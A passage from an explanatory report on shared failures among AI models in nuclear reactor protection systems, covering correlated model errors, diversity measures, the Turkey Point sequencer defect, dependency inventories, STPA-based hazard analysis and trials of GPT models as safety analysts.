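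Mistakes in the answer key could be a less worrying explanation for some of the link between accuracy and agreement, though probably not for agreement this widespread. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. This would affect the best models most, because they make few other errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim's team then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of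 the rejected applicants were presumably badly suited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. But the simulation shows that 20 separate decisions can give little protection against error when the models behind them are alike.

A second model may also be a poor check on the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because wrong answers that matched its own were counted as correct. An engineer who tested one fuel-temperature network against another would likewise miss any error the two shared.

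#### Several programs written by AI

Language models have made it cheap to revive N-version programming. Cost was one of the main obstacles, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many programs written by AI to the same specification. The example plant's supplier could get ten versions of its sensor-filtering program within a day.

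Ten programs written by one model would probably be less diverse than ten written by different people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that code from a language model varied less than the code it was trained on. Changing the prompt or the amount of randomness in the output did not solve this. Using several models should help somewhat, but there is reason for doubt because models share errors in multiple-choice tests. Neither result measures how often AI-written programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's method would measure this directly, and writing the 27 programs, the expensive part of their experiment, would now cost very little.

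### From language models to plant networks

These figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a reactor. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the Eckhardt and Lee formula uses the probability that both are wrong. Two models could agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong and still very rarely get the same question wrong, so the 60% is not an estimate of β.

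The types of answer also differ. A multiple-choice question may have nine wrong answers, but a temperature estimate can only be too high or too low. Two networks that are both badly wrong would therefore err in the same direction half the time even if their errors were unrelated.

Some causes of shared errors are probably weaker in small networks. Language models can pick up the same misconceptions because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing, but a network with three inputs has no such misconceptions to learn. Within the range of its training data, many of its errors may come from noise and from chance variation in training, which could differ a good deal between networks.

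Other reasons to expect shared errors are probably stronger. Two language models have many sources of text, whereas two fuel-temperature networks may both learn from a single simulator and inherit its bias. Better training would then make their errors more alike, because each would reproduce the simulator more exactly. Language models show a similar link between accuracy and shared errors, but the cause is easier to see here.

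The warning against assuming independence therefore carries over to plant networks. That assumption has now failed for human-written programs and for language models, for reasons unrelated to radar or multiple-choice questions. The rate of shared failures would still have to be measured on plant networks themselves. A researcher could train a few dozen of them in different ways, run them on the same simulated accidents, and count how often two or more miss the same trip. Such a test could not reveal the simulator's own bias, but it could show how much the other differences between networks reduce shared failures.

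### What each kind of difference removes

Two AI models can differ in anything from their training runs on the same data set to whether they use data from instruments that measure different things. The differences below are listed roughly from least to most protection against shared failures.

| What differs | Errors this can remove | Errors that may remain shared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Narrow pockets of error that depend on how training started | Missing conditions, simulator bias, wrong readings | Inferred |
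| Architecture | Errors from one design's way of filling gaps in the data | Missing conditions, simulator bias, wrong readings | Measured in language models only |
| Training data | Conditions missing from one data set | Simulator bias, wrong readings | Inferred |
| Simulator | The bias of one simulator | Physics that both simulators get wrong, wrong readings | Inferred |
| Sensor signals | Faults in one set of sensors, and conditions that are hard to recognise from one set of signals | Wrong requirements, misunderstood accidents | Measured only for small changes to the inputs of conventional programs |
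| Physical principle | Most errors of a particular network and its inputs | Wrong requirements, common maintenance mistakes | Inferred, with support from the theory |

The order is a judgement, since nobody has compared all six in one experiment. It would change if, for example, two supposedly different simulators turned out to contain the same equations.

A random seed is the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data. Networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights, so they should make different small errors. They may also behave differently outside their training data, where one network's predictions might level off while another's keep rising. But the same conditions are missing from both networks' training data, so nothing pushes either towards the right answer there. Jeong and colleagues' four separately trained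 versions of an accident model come close to testing whether such networks fail independently. However, redundancy depends on whether the versions failed on the same scenarios, which the average error rate across the four does not show.

A different architecture goes further, because it changes how a network fills gaps in its data. It is the only kind of difference in the table with a measured effect in learned models, and that effect was small. The measurement may overstate the effect of architecture, since language models with the same base architecture often share other things, such as the data or weights they started from.

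Different training data helps only if the data sets have different gaps. Suppose two suppliers each simulate 10,000 accidents at random, but both set a minimum flow of 60% because the same guidance recommends it. The two sets may have no accidents in common, but neither network is trained on flow below 60%. Their weaknesses should overlap less if the suppliers deliberately make their data different, as Littlewood and Miller recommend, with one concentrating on low flow and the other on rapid rises in power. Each network would probably be less accurate outside its speciality, which is a drawback if the plant needs two votes.

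Of the measures discussed so far, only a second simulator can remove simulator bias, and how much it removes depends on how the two simulators were developed. Both may rely on the same old experiments on heat transfer from fuel to coolant, in which case they would share any error in those experiments. The same difficulty arose with conventional programs written by separate teams, because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

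Giving networks different readings protects against sensor faults as well as some network errors. A little evidence exists on the weakest form of this, giving copies of one program slightly different inputs. Paul Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made programs from the 1986 experiment fail, changed them slightly and ran the programs again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. This fits the earlier calculation for the example plant, in which small differences between flow meters helped when the network erred over a narrow range of inputs but not over a wide one. Using different signals, such as neutron flux for one network and coolant temperature for another, should protect better, because a condition that looks ordinary in one signal may look extreme in the other.

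Using a different physical principle reduces shared failures the most because the second system doesn't need to solve the same problem. The example plant could add a conventional trip that acts when coolant flow falls below 75%. The trip would need no estimate of fuel temperature, no training data and no simulator. In the earlier loss-of-flow example, it would shut the reactor down after about 12 seconds, while the network was still accurate. Nuclear engineers already use this approach in conventional systems, and regulators give it some credit. Littlewood and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee independent failures either, since the designers of both systems may find the same accidents hard to handle.

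The benefit also depends on whether the trip using the second principle responds to the accident in question. The example plant's low-pressure trip works on a different principle from the fuel-temperature network, but it did nothing when the network let power rise too far. If the new low-flow trip took its reading from the flow meters that supply the network, a meter stuck at 100% could stop both from responding to a loss of flow. A separate signal, such as the speed of the coolant pumps, would avoid that, though it would not reveal a blocked pipe.

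## Why shared AI dependencies are easily overlooked

Buying two networks helps only if they really are different. A plant's engineers usually have to judge this from drawings, parts lists, test results and readings. Engineers developed these checks for conventional equipment, and two systems that depend on the same model can pass every one of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers miss such a dependence. The best evidence comes from a well-documented defect in conventional software, a study of a conventional control-room display, and regulators' warnings.

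### Drawings and parts lists

Suppose the example plant adds a backup trip system from a second supplier, and this system also contains a neural network that estimates fuel temperature. The system drawing shows two boxes with separate sensors, processors and power supplies. It correctly shows that no cables or signals connect them, but both suppliers started from the same pretrained model and trained it on the same simulator. Even a more detailed drawing would not show this, because it happened before either product reached the plant.

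The reviewer can also consult the parts list, which names the software in each product. For the two trip systems it might look like this, with invented names:

| Item | Main trip system | Backup trip system | On the parts list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Orion 5 | Kestrel 2 | Yes |
| Runtime | RunFast 3 | TensorBox 8 | Yes |
| Network | FuelSense | CoreTemp | Yes |
| Pretrained model | Base-7 | Base-7 | Perhaps not |
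| Source of training data | Simulator S | Simulator S | Perhaps not |

The reviewer is sure to see only the three rows that differ. The simulator and training data are easily left out of a parts list because the list mainly covers what the supplier delivers, and they stay on the supplier's computers. Comparing the delivered files would not help much, because adjusting a pretrained model can change every weight slightly. The two network files would then have different checksums even if the networks had learned most of their behaviour from the same source.

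The suppliers may not know about the overlap. Each could have bought the same base model from a third company under a different product name, and neither has any reason to see the other's contracts. An undisclosed overlap like this might explain why the Google and Writer language models made almost identical mistakes. Only the plant deals with both suppliers, so it alone is well placed to ask them the same questions.

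Systems can also overlap in the ordinary code around a network. Adelard expects commercial software to contain increasing amounts of code written by language models. One model could have written the input filters in both trip systems, and the parts list would include the filters but probably not the model. There is also little guidance on what suppliers should record. In a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) found a lack of guidance on which methods and data suit which applications.

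### Agreement between channels

Technicians routinely compare the readings of redundant channels and investigate any channel that differs from the rest. This works well for hardware because, as Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, its common-cause failures are often spread over time. If identical software fails in every channel at once, however, the comparison shows no difference.

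When all four divisions of the example plant use copies of the same network, their agreement on a temperature does not make the estimate more likely to be right. The copies agree whether they are right or wrong, so if the network has one chance in 100 of being badly wrong in some unusual condition, the chance that the agreed estimate is badly wrong is also one in 100. If the four networks failed independently, agreement would be excellent evidence that the estimate is right, because they would all be badly wrong only one time in 100 million, and their wrong answers would also have to match.

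Agreement among the networks can even lead technicians to suspect the wrong instrument. Suppose the example plant also has a conventional thermometer where the coolant leaves the core, and it shows the coolant getting much too hot while all four networks indicate normal fuel. A technician who follows the usual rule that the odd one out is faulty would recalibrate the thermometer, which was the only correct instrument.

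### One test set for every model

A test set can hide the same gap in every model that engineers try on it. Suppose the example plant commissions 10,000 simulated transients to compare the main and backup networks, and flow never falls below 60% in any of them. The main network is wrong on 40 transients and the backup on 50. If they failed independently, they would be expected to share

10,000 × 0.004 × 0.005 = 0.2

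failures, and the test finds none. The report can truthfully say that the networks are 99.6% and 99.5% accurate and that they made no errors in common. Below 60% flow, both could still be wrong every time. The test of their diversity has the same blind spot as the test of their accuracy.

If the test set had included 20 more transients with low flow, and both networks had failed on all of them, each accuracy score would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points, which a buyer could overlook. But the number of shared failures would have risen from none to 20, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Counting shared failures is therefore much more informative than comparing averages, provided that the test set contains the condition under which both networks fail.

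Choosing those conditions is harder for AI than for conventional software. Adelard notes that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, and that this limits what testing can achieve. Without a specification of the conditions, the people who build the test set may well take them from the same guidance or simulator as the people who built the training set. Developers often sample the validation data, used to check a model during training, from the training data itself. They normally keep the final test data separate, but it may still come from the same simulator.

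### The Turkey Point load sequencers

A case from 1994 shows how long a defect in several identical systems can survive testing. The Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida had four load sequencers, two for each of its two reactors. When an accident signal arrives, a sequencer starts the emergency pumps and fans one after another to avoid overloading their power supply. The sequencers used conventional software with no AI.

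The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, described the defect in an event report, NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995). Each sequencer tested itself in a cycle of sixteen steps that lasted about an hour each. A real accident signal was supposed to stop the test and start the equipment. In five of the steps, a signal that arrived 15 seconds or more into the step stopped the test but left a block in place that kept some or all of the equipment from starting. The defect did not affect accidents in which the plant also lost outside power.

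All four sequencers had the defect. While the self-test was running, each had a 25% chance of failing to respond to an accident signal from its own part of the plant, and about a 6% chance of failing to respond to one from the other reactor.

The event report and an inspection report by the NRC (1994) show how the defect escaped notice for three years:

- The designer had added the block so that operators could reset the accident signal after a power loss without stopping the pumps. He or she mistakenly applied it to accidents without a power loss too, and neither the designer nor an independent verifier noticed how it would interact with the self-test.
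- The factory and pre-operational tests did not try a real signal during every step of the self-test.
- The sequencers worked properly in a false alarm in March 1992 and during Hurricane Andrew that August, but the self-test was off both times.
- Full tests of the emergency equipment in November 1992 and May 1993 succeeded with the self-test running, presumably because no signal arrived during a harmful step.
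- In May 1994 an emergency pump failed to start after a false signal. Staff inspected two sequencers, found nothing wrong, could not reproduce the failure and called it intermittent.

On 3 November 1994 a different pump failed to start during a test. A manual test of its sequencer succeeded an hour later, and technicians found no obvious fault. Engineers identified the defect that afternoon by studying the logic diagrams and experimenting on an identical sequencer in the training building.

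Only one pump failed each time, probably because the other sequencers were at harmless steps in their own cycles. A defect in all four sequencers therefore looked like a random fault in one. Unlike in cases of false agreement, the channel that differed from the others really had failed.

In a February 1993 notice, the NRC had also warned plants, including Turkey Point, about a weakness that another plant had discovered in its own sequencer's self-test in July 1992. Turkey Point's response dealt with other issues in the notice and did not examine the self-test.

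Even the investigation missed problems at first. Outside consultants found a second software error, which could stop a spray pump from starting if a signal arrived within a 60-millisecond window. A July 1995 supplement to *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* describes a third problem, which engineers found in June while checking the repair for the first two. If an accident signal arrived during a particular half-second after a loss of outside power, circuit breakers that supply safety equipment might not close. This could happen on all four sequencers.

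No accident occurred while the defect was present, and the owner estimated that it had raised the plant's core damage frequency by only about 3%. But the defect went unnoticed even though everyone at Turkey Point knew that the four sequencers ran the same program. With two AI products from different suppliers, plant staff might not even know that the products share a component. A neural network also lacks logic diagrams like the ones that let the engineers trace this error in an afternoon.

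### A maintenance tool with no safety role

Engineers examine equipment more closely if its failure could affect safety. This is sensible, but it can lead them to overlook indirect effects. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example in which AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. They include it in their discussion of systems whose failure has little or no direct effect on safety. A reviewer sees a tool that reads maintenance records, advises people and has no connection to the reactor's protection. The reviewer may miss that less maintenance could make the turbine trip more often, which would place extra demand on the safety systems.

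Suppose the turbine trips the reactor once every two years and other causes trip it equally often, so the trip system faces one demand a year. If it fails on 5 demands in 100,000, as in the earlier calculation for conventional equipment, the plant can expect 0.00005 failures a year. The tool then recommends inspecting the turbine's valves less often, and turbine trips triple. The trip system now faces two demands a year, and the expected number of failures doubles, although nobody has changed the trip system.

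Careful reviews of an AI advisory tool and a trip system could both miss that bad advice from the tool might increase demands on the trip system. The tool's reviewer would ask how bad advice could affect the turbine, and might conclude that the plant would lose some electricity output. The trip system's reviewer would probably take the number of demands from records that predate the tool. The three regulators acknowledge that existing engineering practices may not highlight such secondary effects.

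Plants watch turbine trips closely because each one is expensive, so someone would probably notice the increase within a few years. The problem is more serious if the same tool also advises on emergency cooling pumps, as in the case considered earlier, because pumps on standby can deteriorate without anyone noticing. If the plant first approved the tool for turbine work, the people responsible for the pumps might see it as an established product and not ask what else depends on it. Adelard recommends studying the whole system around an AI component before analysing the component itself, which would make it easier to see when a tool has spread from one system to another.

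### Operators who see the same estimate

Safety analyses often rely on operators to act if an automatic system fails. This was reasonable at Turkey Point, where operators begin the emergency procedure by checking that the emergency pumps have started and starting them by hand if they have not. In simulator exercises with failed sequencers and outside power available, six crews got all the available safety equipment running within 3 minutes 15 seconds. They could do this because the defect stopped the equipment from starting automatically but did not affect the instruments that showed whether it was running.

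In the example plant, the automatic trip and the operators' display use the same network. A reviewer sees an automatic function and a person with a manual switch, which look like two layers of defence. Suppose model errors defeat the automatic trip on 5 demands in 10,000, and operators with good information miss one needed manual trip in ten. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 5 demands in 100,000. But the error that defeats the automatic trip also makes the display show a normal temperature. The operators would then miss nearly all of these trips, so both layers would fail on close to 5 demands in 10,000.

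The same problem can arise without AI. In *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022) studied a display that warns of poor core cooling in the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. They pieced together its layout from public documents. They assumed that its two divisions were identical and that operators rely entirely on its data, so that wrong information always leads to a wrong decision. On these assumptions, they found 43 software failures, any one of which could by itself lead to operators failing to trip the reactor.

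That number overstates the danger in the real plant, because the analysis left out three other display systems, one entirely analogue, that operators can use to find out what is happening. The example plant's operators would need something similar, such as a display of raw coolant temperature and neutron flux readings that don't pass through the network.

Adelard warns that operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. This is demanding even with good instruments, and close to impossible if the evidence comes from the system they suspect. Chen and colleagues assumed how operators would respond rather than testing it, so their study does not measure how often a real crew would notice a wrong estimate.

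### Whether existing reviews would catch a shared model

Nuclear reviewers may still catch shared AI dependencies, because they have looked for shared causes of failure for more than fifty years. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such causes. Reviewers now use Branch Technical Position 7-19, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). Besides identical copies of software, it warns about identical requirements or designs, unidentified dependencies, and shared resources such as networks, controllers and display stations.

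This argument is strong when the sharing is of the simplest kinds. The reviewers examine an analysis that assumes a common-cause failure and checks whether the rest of the plant can cope. They don't have to find the defect, or even understand the network. If four divisions contain the same program, the analysis can assume that all four fail. Neither agreement between the channels nor a good test score counts in the plant's favour.

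But the analysis can only combine failures that someone has recognised as related. The main and backup networks have different suppliers, names and files, so a reviewer could reasonably treat them as diverse. In the NRC guidance, "software" also includes firmware and logic produced with software-based development systems. A reviewer would probably count a network's weights under this definition, although it does not mention them. Training data and simulators are harder to include because they never run in the plant. The warning about unidentified dependencies covers them in principle, but it contains no instruction to check for them.

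The guidance also concerns digital control and protection equipment, so reviewers who apply it would not normally examine a turbine-maintenance tool. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that existing nuclear standards for software development tools could be a starting point for AI, but they say that existing safety standards were not written with AI in mind and that developers will have to work out what else they need to do.

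The table gives a judgement of how well existing practice covers each blind spot, based on the written guidance and not on actual reviews.

| What could escape notice | Covered by existing practice? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one network in several divisions | Yes | Reviewers already look for identical software |
| One estimate used by protection and display | Mostly | Reviewers look for shared resources, but must trace the estimate to every user |
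| One pretrained model in two suppliers' products | Mostly not | Names, files and parts lists can all differ |
| Common training data or simulator | Mostly not | Neither is part of the installed system |
| Identical errors in agreeing channels | In design review, but not in daily checks | Technicians look for a channel that differs |
| A gap in a shared test set | Partly | Reviewers know that testing is incomplete, but may not compare the test data with the training data |
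| A non-safety tool that increases demands | Partly | Regulators have described the problem, but separate reviews can miss it |

The two rows marked "mostly not" matter most when the plant relies on the second product as its backup. Analysts would assume that the main network fails and then count on the backup to shut the reactor down, although the same error could cause both to fail.

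## How analysts can find shared dependencies before deployment

To find out whether the example plant's two trip systems share a defect, analysts have to examine both what the suppliers delivered and how they built their networks. Published methods for finding shared software in conventional digital systems cover part of this search, and the rest requires extensions for AI. The five-step procedure below combines the published methods with these extensions.

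| Step | What the analysts do | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every safety function and trace each AI component behind it to its origins | Proposed for AI |
| 2 | Group the functions that share an item, and count the possible groups | Published for conventional software; the AI categories are proposed |
| 3 | Work out how each command or piece of information could be unsafe | Published; tracing it back to training is proposed |
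| 4 | Assume that each group fails, and check what still works | Published; grouping by training history is proposed |
| 5 | Run the models on the same hard conditions and count joint errors | Published for conventional programs; proposed for plant networks |

The proposed parts have no record of use at a nuclear plant, so the case for them rests on argument and the worked example.

### The dependency inventory

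The inventory starts from the safety functions, because a list that starts from AI products tends to leave out tools with no safety role. For each function, the analysts ask what information it acts on and how engineers chose its limits. If the answer involves an AI component, they trace that component back to:

- its weights, with a version number and checksum
- the pretrained model it started from, and any earlier model behind that one
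- its training data, including the simulator, the simulator's version and the range of conditions
- its input-processing software, runtime and compiler
- any AI tool that wrote its code, proposed its limits or chose its test cases
- its supplier, and any online service it needs

Each entry is a named item, "none" or "unknown". Analysts should treat "unknown" as shared, since otherwise a supplier could make its product look independent by saying nothing. The plant should ask every supplier the same questions, because two suppliers may use different names for the same data, such as "Simulator S" and "internal accident library".

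Analysts could trace dependencies indefinitely, from a simulator to the experiments behind it and then to the thermometers in those experiments. A practical stopping point is a physical measurement that someone can check independently.

The next table shows the result for the example plant, which has the main and backup trip systems described earlier. The main system uses a network called FuelSense, and the backup uses one called CoreTemp. Both networks are based on the pretrained model Base-7. The low-pressure trip is conventional. Engineers used one AI assistant to set the limits for every trip and for emergency cooling.

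| Function | FuelSense weights | Base-7 | Simulator S | Main flow meters | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency actuation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator display | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backup trip | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low-pressure trip | No | No | No | No | Yes |

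Each column lists the functions that one faulty item could affect. Base-7 and Simulator S connect the backup trip to every function it is supposed to back up. The low-pressure trip contains no AI, but it still appears in the last column.

### Forming and counting the groups

In a 2024 Idaho National Laboratory report, Shorthill and colleagues give a formula for the number of possible common-cause groups. The laboratory had earlier found these groups hard to identify because it lacked a structured method. The researchers sort coupling factors into three categories, which are common inputs, common functional requirements and common software designs. For each category with N factors, they count the 2^N − 1 ways to choose at least one factor, then multiply the counts for all the categories.

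The laboratory's example has one input, two functions (reactor trip and emergency actuation) and two software designs. Each pair allows three choices: the first, the second or both. The number of groups is therefore

(2¹ − 1) × (2² − 1) × (2² − 1) = 1 × 3 × 3 = 9

Training data could be a fourth category. If the systems use two sources of training data, the count rises to 9 × 3 = 27. If one source serves them all, the new category contributes 2¹ − 1 = 1 and the count stays at 9, exactly as if nobody had considered training data. The count therefore rises with variety rather than with sharing. It cannot reveal sharing that nobody listed, and a low count is no reason for comfort. (Analysts also have to leave out any category with no coupling factors, because it would contribute zero and wipe out the whole product.)

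A second formula gives the number of failure events that analysts must model for each component. In the laboratory's example this is

1 + (2⁰ × 2¹ × 2¹) = 5

The total of five counts the component's failure on its own and four common-cause events from the groups it belongs to. The last line of the published equation omits the "1 +", which would give four, but the report's examples correctly use five.

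For the example plant, take the five functions that use a network. The main and backup trips have the same functional requirement, so there are four requirements. There are also two networks, two sets of flow meters, one pretrained model and one simulator:

15 × 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 135

Most of these groups describe equipment that the plant doesn't have, such as a CoreTemp network that controls power. Only 24 match real equipment. Fifteen of them involve FuelSense alone, one involves CoreTemp alone, and eight involve both networks.

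Those eight matter most, but a reviewer could easily dismiss them as unlikely. The reviewer can find two reasons to keep them in the inventory, Base-7 and Simulator S, but none in the formula, which only lists them.

The analysts can then keep only the largest group for each shared item, which leaves five groups, one for each column of the inventory. If the plant can cope when an item defeats everything that depends on it, it will usually cope when the item defeats only some of those dependents.

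### Unsafe control actions

Analysts can use a group to identify which functions could fail together, but not how. For that, they can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. They define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause those commands. This can uncover accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

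A command can be unsafe in four ways. The cases below all come from the example plant.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when the plant needs it | No trip in a loss of flow, because the estimate levels off at 1,350°C |
| The command comes when the plant does not need it | A trip during a restart with cold coolant, because the estimate is far too high |
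| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A trip 15 seconds late, because of a mistake in the scaling table |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Emergency cooling stops while the fuel is hot, because the estimate has fallen to normal |

The last type applies only to continuous actions such as cooling. A trip is over once the control rods are in.

STPA normally leaves redundant equipment out of the control drawing until its final part. Zhang and colleagues warn that analysts may then overlook common-cause failures, since a drawing with one box for "trip system" does not show four identical computers. Idaho National Laboratory therefore developed a redundancy-guided version, RESHA. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, set out its seven steps:

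1. Draw the system in detail, including its redundant parts.
2. Build a fault tree, a diagram that traces the loss of a function back to combinations of smaller failures. At this stage it contains only hardware failures.
3. Find the unsafe control actions one layer at a time, starting with whole divisions and moving down to the units and modules inside them.
4. Add the relevant ones to the fault tree as software failures.
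5. Add common-cause failures wherever identical components could make the same mistake.
6. Find the smallest combinations of failures that defeat the function.
7. Look for the causes of the most serious failures and ways to remove them.

#### What RESHA found in conventional systems

The 2020 paper applies RESHA to a conventional four-division trip system similar to those in modern plants. The analysis produced 196 unsafe control actions. In the main protection system by itself, thirteen events could each prevent a trip, and all thirteen were common-cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software. The software failures involved trip commands that were missing or late. (One passage says the analysts used missing and unneeded commands, but the results use missing and late ones, which make more sense for a failure to trip.)

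The complete system, which also had a diverse protection system and manual controls in two separate rooms, looked much safer. At least four failures were needed to defeat it, but without the manual controls, any of 52 pairs of failures could do so.

The operators therefore made a large difference, but only because the analysis treated them as independent of the automatic systems, which the example plant's operators are not.

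RESHA has also helped with a real design, a safety actuation system from the reactor supplier GE-Hitachi. Shorthill's 2024 report describes its use on two early versions of the system. The newer version added voting devices to every division, and the analysts found that an independent failure in one division could no longer block the others. They also identified two software failures that could affect all the voting devices, whereas the company's own fault tree had a single general one. They noticed, too, that a faulty bypass unit could take several channels out of service at once and stop the system from acting. That unit was outside the equipment they had set out to model, which is a good reason to define the scope of such an analysis broadly.

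#### Adapting the method to a learned model

A network that estimates temperature gives no commands, so an analysis of commands alone would miss it. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they studied a conventional control-room display, so they added a second kind of event, the unsafe information flow, in which one component passes false data to another component or to a person who acts on it. FuelSense's estimate fits this description well.

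The proposed extension for AI would include information flows that took place during development. Analysts would add Simulator S, Base-7 and the AI assistant to the control drawing, with arrows to everything they helped create. A biased simulator would then appear as a source of false data for both FuelSense and CoreTemp, although neither network is connected to it in the finished plant.

Researchers have adapted STPA to learned systems in other fields. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a version called DeepSTPA and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking in cars. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural-network controller with a separate runtime safeguard. For nuclear plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*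 (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a suggestion to use the laboratory's wider framework, which includes RESHA, on the learned digital twins of the NAMAC control system. None of this work shows how well STPA would reveal that two suppliers share training data.

### Making each group fail

The next step uses the block method that Preckshot described for the NRC in 1994 in NUREG/CR-6303. Analysts divide the equipment into blocks and group those that are too alike to count as diverse. They then assume that all the blocks in a group fail together, while the other blocks respond correctly to their inputs, even if those inputs are wrong. Whether the plant appears safe depends heavily on which blocks the analysts count as alike. Extending the method to AI means counting two blocks as alike if they share a column in the inventory, even if their names or suppliers differ.

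Each group has to fail both silently, by doing nothing when the plant needs it, and spuriously. For the example plant, the silent case takes place during a loss of flow and the spurious case during normal operation:

| Faulty item | Silent failure in a loss of flow | Spurious failure in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| FuelSense weights | No main trip or emergency cooling, and a normal display; **the backup trip works** | Needless trip and emergency cooling |
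| Base-7 | As above, but **the backup trip also fails** | Needless trip by both systems, and emergency cooling |
| Simulator S | As for Base-7 | As for Base-7 |
| Main flow meters | As for FuelSense | As for FuelSense |
| AI assistant | All the limits may be too lax, so every trip is late or absent | All the limits may be too strict, so the reactor trips needlessly |

The low-pressure trip does not help in any of the silent cases, because losing flow heats the coolant and tends to raise its pressure.

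A reviewer working only from the drawings would have found the first and fourth rows, because the drawings show the identical software and the shared flow meters. The reviewer would have concluded that the backup trip covers both, but would have missed the second and third rows, where one fault in Base-7 or Simulator S could leave the plant with no automatic trip while the operators see a normal temperature.

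The spurious failures would not have revealed the backup's dependence on the main system, which matters only when neither system acts. The reactor shuts down and the cooling starts whether one trip system acts or both do, so the first three rows look much the same.

The block method is pessimistic here because further training may have removed an inherited error from one or both networks. The last step tests whether the two networks fail together.

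### Testing the models together

In joint-error testing, the analysts count how often both networks fail on the same transient, as Knight and Leveson did with conventional programs. The analysts choose test conditions from the earlier steps, such as very low flow, cold restarts and failed sensors, instead of relying on the suppliers' test sets.

Suppose the example plant runs 500 transients in which the fuel exceeds the trip limit of 1,400°C. A network misses a transient if its estimate stays below the limit. The results are invented:

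| Conditions | Transients | FuelSense misses | CoreTemp misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow falls below 60% | 100 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| All others | 400 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 500 | 30 | 25 | 18 |

If the networks failed independently, both would be expected to miss

500 × (30/500) × (25/500) = 1.5

transients, but they missed 18. CoreTemp missed only 5% of all the transients, which might persuade a buyer that it is a good backup. However, it missed 18 of the 30 that FuelSense missed, or 60%, and those are the only ones for which the plant needs it. These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the analysts deliberately chose hard cases.

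The count shows that the networks fail together but not why. To find the cause, the analysts could train a third network on Simulator S without starting from Base-7. If it missed most of the same 18 transients, the training data would be the likelier cause, and replacing Base-7 would not help much. If it got most of them right, Base-7 would be the likelier cause. Training several networks would be better, because the result from a single one could be due to chance.

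As in the EBR-II study, the test cannot reveal simulator bias if Simulator S also supplies the reference temperatures. Some of the transients should come from a second simulator or from measurements, such as data from a laboratory test loop. If the networks agree with Simulator S but estimate temperatures 80°C lower than the measurements imply, the error probably comes from the simulator.

### Trials of GPT models as analysts

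This analysis takes time and experienced people. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that software developers rarely use methods such as STPA partly because they are laborious and require experts. They propose having language models do part of the work while people oversee the critical steps.

In their 2024 report, Shorthill and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They gave the models three tasks, the first on a car's automatic emergency brake and the other two on the conventional digital protection system of the APR1400 reactor.

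| Task | What the models achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| STPA of the brake | Read a simple flow diagram correctly without help, then listed hazards, unsafe control actions and their possible causes | An early attempt did not link the hazards to the scenarios that lead to losses |
| STPA of the protection system | Described the structure of one channel correctly after step-by-step guidance, then completed the analysis | With only the full design document or a bare diagram, misread parts of the structure, especially complex links and those between channels |
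| Defence-in-depth and diversity assessment | Extracted the decision steps from draft NRC guidance and concluded that the system needed a detailed assessment | Mixed up material from different sections when reading tables in long documents |

The models needed a lot of help with the second task. The researchers prepared a dictionary of components, symbols and ambiguous connections, added parts of the diagram gradually, and had a person check the answer at two points. The final structure was correct, but by then people had interpreted much of the diagram themselves.

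The published analysis of the protection system also lacks detail relevant to common-cause failure. It lists six unsafe control actions, none of which concerns a late command. None of its four accident scenarios involves the same software defect in several channels. In one scenario, a single sensor failure causes a missed trip, which redundant channels should normally prevent. By contrast, the laboratory's own RESHA study found 196 unsafe control actions in a similar system, and every failure that could defeat the main protection by itself was common-cause. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the researchers had asked GPT for a short summary.

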